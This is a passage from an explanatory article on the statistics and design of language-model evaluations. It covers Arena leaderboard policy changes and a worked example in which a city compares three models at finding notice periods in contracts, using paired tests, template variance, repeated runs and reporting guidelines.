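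Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the organisers' first replies missed the main point, which was the unpublished scores. Willison wanted each top model's entry to list how many variants the vendor had tested and how the other variants had scored.

The site has since tightened its rules. Under LMArena's May policy (2025), if a vendor had tested more than ten variants at once, a model's score counted as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. In September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began labelling the score of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it had enough new votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the site, now called Arena, has annualised revenue of $100 million from its paid evaluation service. Arena's April policy (2026) requires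 vendors to confirm in writing that the model they tested is identical to the one they will release. This addresses the problem with Llama 4 but would not reveal how many other variants a vendor had tried.

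## An evaluation design that combines the remedies

Suppose a city government wants a language model to read thousands of old supplier contracts and find the notice period in each, the number of days' warning the city must give before ending the contract. It is considering Models A, B and C, each from a different vendor. Model C is open-weight. City staff have already read 700 contracts and recorded the correct notice periods. They reserve 500 of these contracts for the test and use the other 200 for preparation. The city, the models and their scores are invented.

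### Choosing the claim

The city first has to decide what it wants to be able to say about the models, because each claim calls for different prompts.

| Claim | Prompts | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| A is better as shipped | Ordinary requests typed into each vendor's app | The vendor's defaults |
| A is better with typical prompts | The same ten templates for every model | Chosen by the city and recorded |
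| A is better at its best | A separate prompt for each model, after equal tuning | Chosen by the city and recorded |

Each department will write its own instructions, so the city makes the second claim its main one. It also tests the third, because a central team may take over the work later. It skips the first, since nobody will paste thousands of contracts into a chat window. The city writes down this choice before running any tests. Otherwise it could emphasise whichever claim favoured the model it already liked after seeing the results.

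### Rules to settle before the test

The city records each model's exact version, using a dated name if the vendor offers one, along with the reasoning effort, output limit and other settings. *Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz, Risse and colleagues, shows why the version matters. It repeated a study of hate-speech detection that had identified its model only as GPT-4. The version gpt-4-0613 was right 88.7% of the time and found 82% of the hateful posts, while gpt-4-0125-preview was right 77.2% of the time and found 41%.

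The city should run all three models on the same days and interleave their requests, so that a change or fault in its own software affects them equally. A week later, it should rerun 50 contracts to check for changes made by the vendors.

The design splits the 200 preparation contracts into 100 for training and 100 for validation. Contracts drafted from the same standard form stay in one set, because a prompt tuned on a form would have an unfair advantage on near-copies of it in the test.

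A model may answer with a number of days, "no notice period stated" or "unsure". If the answer is "unsure", a clerk reads the contract. The city estimates that a false answer wastes twice as much time as a correct one saves, so it deducts two points for each false answer. Every template therefore includes an instruction to answer only when at least two-thirds sure.

The city's software will retry once if it cannot parse a reply, so the test allows every model one such retry, with the same message. For server faults, "unsure" replies and refusals, the city follows the retry rules from the section on scoring.

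Finally, the city runs a pilot, testing every template and model on 30 of the preparation contracts. The pilot can expose a template that produces unreadable replies and roughly show where the uncertainty comes from. Messing ran a 30-question pilot on MMLU to decide whether to use the remaining calls for more questions, prompts or repeats. With large budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with running every question once on a single prompt.

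### Running and grading the test

Staff from six departments each write a template, and models from two vendors paraphrase them to make four more. Two people confirm that all ten templates specify the same task. The city randomly assigns 50 test contracts to each template and uses the same pairings for every model, so each model answers 500 requests.

In the tuned arm, every model starts from the same short prompt. Optimisers from two vendors each run two searches per model, with 24 proposals in each search. The city tests all four resulting prompts on the 500 contracts and reports the average and range of their scores. Checking the proposals on the validation contracts takes 9,600 calls per model, far more than the main test.

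A program compares each answer with the key, which lists acceptable forms such as "90 days" and "ninety days". If the program can't read an answer, a person who doesn't know which model wrote it grades it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample, so city staff check 100 of the program's verdicts for each model. Even if they find no mistakes, the program's true error rate could be as high as 3%.

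The answer key can also be wrong, so someone rereads the contract whenever all three models agree on an answer that differs from the key. This treats the models alike, whereas rechecking only one model's answers that were marked wrong would favour that model.

### Comparing two models contract by contract

Model A gets 420 of the 500 contracts right (84%) and Model B gets 400 right (80%). Treating the scores as independent gives A's four-point lead a 95% interval of ±4.8 points. But both models read the same contracts, and both tend to do well on the easy ones. A paired comparison accounts for this by measuring the difference between the models on each contract.

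| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 360 | 60 |
| A wrong | 40 | 40 |

The 400 contracts on which both models were right or both were wrong don't favour either one. The lead comes from the other 100, or 20% of the total, which split 60 to 40. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula, which for right-or-wrong answers amounts to:

standard error of the lead = √((share of contracts only one model got right − lead²) / number of contracts)

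Here the standard error is √((0.20 − 0.04²) / 500) = 0.020, or 2.0 points. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of ±3.9 points, which puts A's lead between 0.1 and 7.9 points and only just excludes zero. McNemar's exact test, which uses the split of 60 to 40 directly, gives a p-value of 0.057, slightly above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

This calculation treats the contracts as independent. If the city had extracted five facts from each contract, it would have 2,500 answers but still only 500 contracts, and one bad scan could spoil all five answers from a contract. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a test with several questions about each passage, and found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. The simplest remedy is to average the five results for each contract and compare those averages.

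Three models make three pairs to compare. If the models were equally good, at least one pair would still appear significantly different about 12% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to a single test of whether any of the models differ. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can instead test every pair and apply Holm's correction. The smallest p-value must then be below 0.017, the next below 0.025 and the largest below 0.05.

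The penalty can change the result as well. Suppose A gave 50 false answers and was unsure 30 times, while B gave 40 false answers and was unsure 60 times. After deducting two points for each false answer, A has 420 − 100 = 320 points and B has 400 − 80 = 320. If the city has estimated the harm of a false answer correctly, A's higher accuracy gives it no overall advantage. The same paired method can be applied to the difference in points on each contract, but the interval is usually wider because the models can now differ by up to three points on a single contract.

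### Adding the error from the templates

The ±3.9 covers the choice of contracts but not the choice of templates. If the model-by-prompt interaction has a standard deviation of three points, ten templates leave a prompt-related standard error of 1.3 points. The two errors are independent, so their squares add:

combined standard error = √(2.0² + 1.3²) = 2.4 points

The 95% interval is then about ±4.7 points, from −0.7 to 8.7. A is still probably more accurate, but B could easily be as accurate or slightly more so.

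The city can check this from how much A's lead varies across the ten templates, as in the earlier comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Here each template has its own 50 contracts, so the result already includes both kinds of error, and adding the contract error again would count it twice. Ten leads give only a rough estimate of that variation, so the multiplier should be 2.26 instead of 1.96, which would give about ±5.4 points in this example.

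Leaving out the error that comes from the choice of judge and prompt matters more as a test grows. Messing simulated samples of votes from Chatbot Arena and calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals using one judge model and one grading prompt. With 2,000 matches, those intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

The city could have foreseen this problem. A real difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 6.7 points here, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If A's true lead is four points, that chance is only about 40%. Raising it to 80% would take more than 5,000 contracts with ten templates, or about 1,700 with twenty equally varied templates.

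A regression that estimates each question's difficulty can replace these hand calculations. NIST applied such regressions to 22 leading models on three benchmarks, and in many cases the regressions measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### Repeating the runs

A model may answer the same request differently from one run to the next, which will account for some of the 100 disagreements between A and B. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that variation between runs was usually larger than variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to be significantly different if the evaluator treats the scores separately. Pairing reduces this to eight points, and pairing with averages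 over many runs reduces it to between two and four.

Repeats cannot remove the uncertainty from having only 500 contracts. They are more informative if the city pairs each contract with a different template in each run. The table assumes that half the paired variance on each contract comes from variation between runs.

| Design | Calls per model | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| One template, one run | 500 | ±9.2 |
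| Ten templates, one run | 500 | ±4.7 |
| Twenty templates, one run | 500 | ±4.3 |
| Ten templates, three runs | 1,500 | ±4.1 |
| Twenty templates, three runs | 1,500 | ±3.7 |
| Ten templates, one run, 250 contracts | 250 | ±6.1 |

Using ten templates instead of one halves the interval without extra calls. Three runs also help, but a four-point lead becomes clear only when the city also doubles the number of templates.

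Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steady results with fewer runs. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which averaging over runs does not reduce. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, support this. The total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but at 0.2 most of it came from the questions.

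### What researchers should report and what they do report

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) contains eight guidelines, last revised in June 2026. The guidelines require researchers to report the exact model version, the settings and the date of the study, to publish all prompts, and to specify which prompts they used with which models. Researchers must also state whether they checked that the results hold for other models or at other times.

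The guidelines recommend, but do not require, publishing the raw outputs, repeating the runs, testing differences statistically, sorting the errors into types and including an open-weight model. Most of the requirements therefore concern disclosure, while most of the advice on method is optional. Disclosure makes a weak comparison easier to recognise, but a study could still rank three vendors' models after one run with one template and comply, provided that it reported this and discussed the limitations.

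The city also follows the recommendations and publishes every template, tuned prompt, raw reply and verdict, after removing confidential details from the contracts. Readers who disagree with the penalty or the scoring program can use the raw replies to recalculate the ranking without paying for new runs. Later researchers can also rerun Model C with the same weights.

Official guidance is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until March 31, 2026, and the International Network's guide builds on that draft.

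Published research has often fallen well short of these standards. In an audit presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Evertz and colleagues examined 72 papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers' authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found.

| Pitfall | Papers affected |
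|---|---|
| Too little detail to identify the model throughout the paper | 73.6% |
| Conclusions extended to untested models | 47.2% |
| One fixed prompt for all models, or an inadequate prompt | 31.9% |

None of the papers discussed the first of these problems, although it is the easiest to fix. The finding that every paper had a pitfall is less damning than it sounds, because the list is broad and includes some debatable practices. For example, a supporter of standard prompts would not count using one prompt for all models as a pitfall. The reviewers' initial agreement was also only moderate, with an average kappa of 0.55, though they discussed their differences before reaching a verdict. The papers are from 2023 and 2024, so the audit cannot show whether reporting has improved since.

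Missing details make results hard to reproduce. Baltes and colleagues cite a study of 85 papers from two software-engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and supplied code or data. Only five of those 18 supplied enough material to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results.

### Rewriting a "threats to validity" paragraph

Research papers often deal with such problems in a section called "threats to validity". Baltes and colleagues object to sections that list general problems with language models without explaining how they affect the study in question. A weak version for the city's test might read:

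> Language models are non-deterministic and sensitive to prompts, which may have affected our results. They may also hallucinate. We tested models from three vendors to reduce bias, but our findings may not generalise to other models. Future work should test more models and prompts.

All of this is true, but it would be equally true of almost any comparison. A reader cannot tell whether the prompts could have changed the winner, or what "reduce bias" means. A better version gives the size of each problem and limits the claim accordingly:

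> Model A found the correct notice period in 84% of 500 contracts and Model B in 80%. The 95% interval for A's lead, which allows for our choice of contracts and of ten templates, runs from −0.7 to 8.7 points, so we do not claim that A is more accurate. The two models tie under the penalty we set in advance for false answers. Staff from six departments wrote six of the templates and language models paraphrased them to make the other four, so all ten may resemble one another more than other cities' prompts would. We ran the test on November 9 and 10, 2026. When we repeated 50 contracts a week later, each model's total changed by at most one, but this check could have missed a small change by a vendor. All the contracts are in English and come from one city. We tested one model from each vendor, so the results do not describe the vendors' other models.

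The second version is longer, but a buyer can act on it. It also commits the city to an unexciting result, which may be one reason authors prefer the first.

### What to cut when money is short

The tuned arm should be the first part to cut unless the main claim depends on it. Tuning alone takes about twenty times as many calls as the main test, and testing the tuned prompts adds more. Tuning only the two leading models would take fewer calls, but it could exclude the model that would have improved the most.

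The city should cut repeated runs next. In Messing's MMLU experiment, an evaluator who ran each question three times with one prompt had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as one who followed the recommendations from the pilot. This is consistent with Wang's finding, because Messing's repeats replaced new questions, whereas Wang considered repeats on a fixed set of questions. Repeats are worth paying for once the city has used all its labelled contracts.

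The city could also stop testing a model that is far behind, but it must set the rule for this in advance. For example, it could drop any model that trails the leader by more than 20 points after the first 100 contracts.

Using fewer contracts is a last resort for reducing model fees, but labelling the contracts may cost more than running the models. If two people each spend five minutes on each of the 700 contracts, labelling takes about 117 hours. Without a tuned arm, the city needs only a few dozen preparation contracts for the pilot, which saves more than 25 of those hours.

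Reducing the number of templates saves almost no work, since each run uses only one template per contract. Recording versions, fixing the rules in advance and publishing the outputs also add almost no work.

If the city wants something without an answer key, such as a summary of each contract, it would need judge models, and a second and third judge would be worth more than most other extras. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, going from one judge with one grading prompt to three judges with three prompts each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats per judge cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only another 5%.
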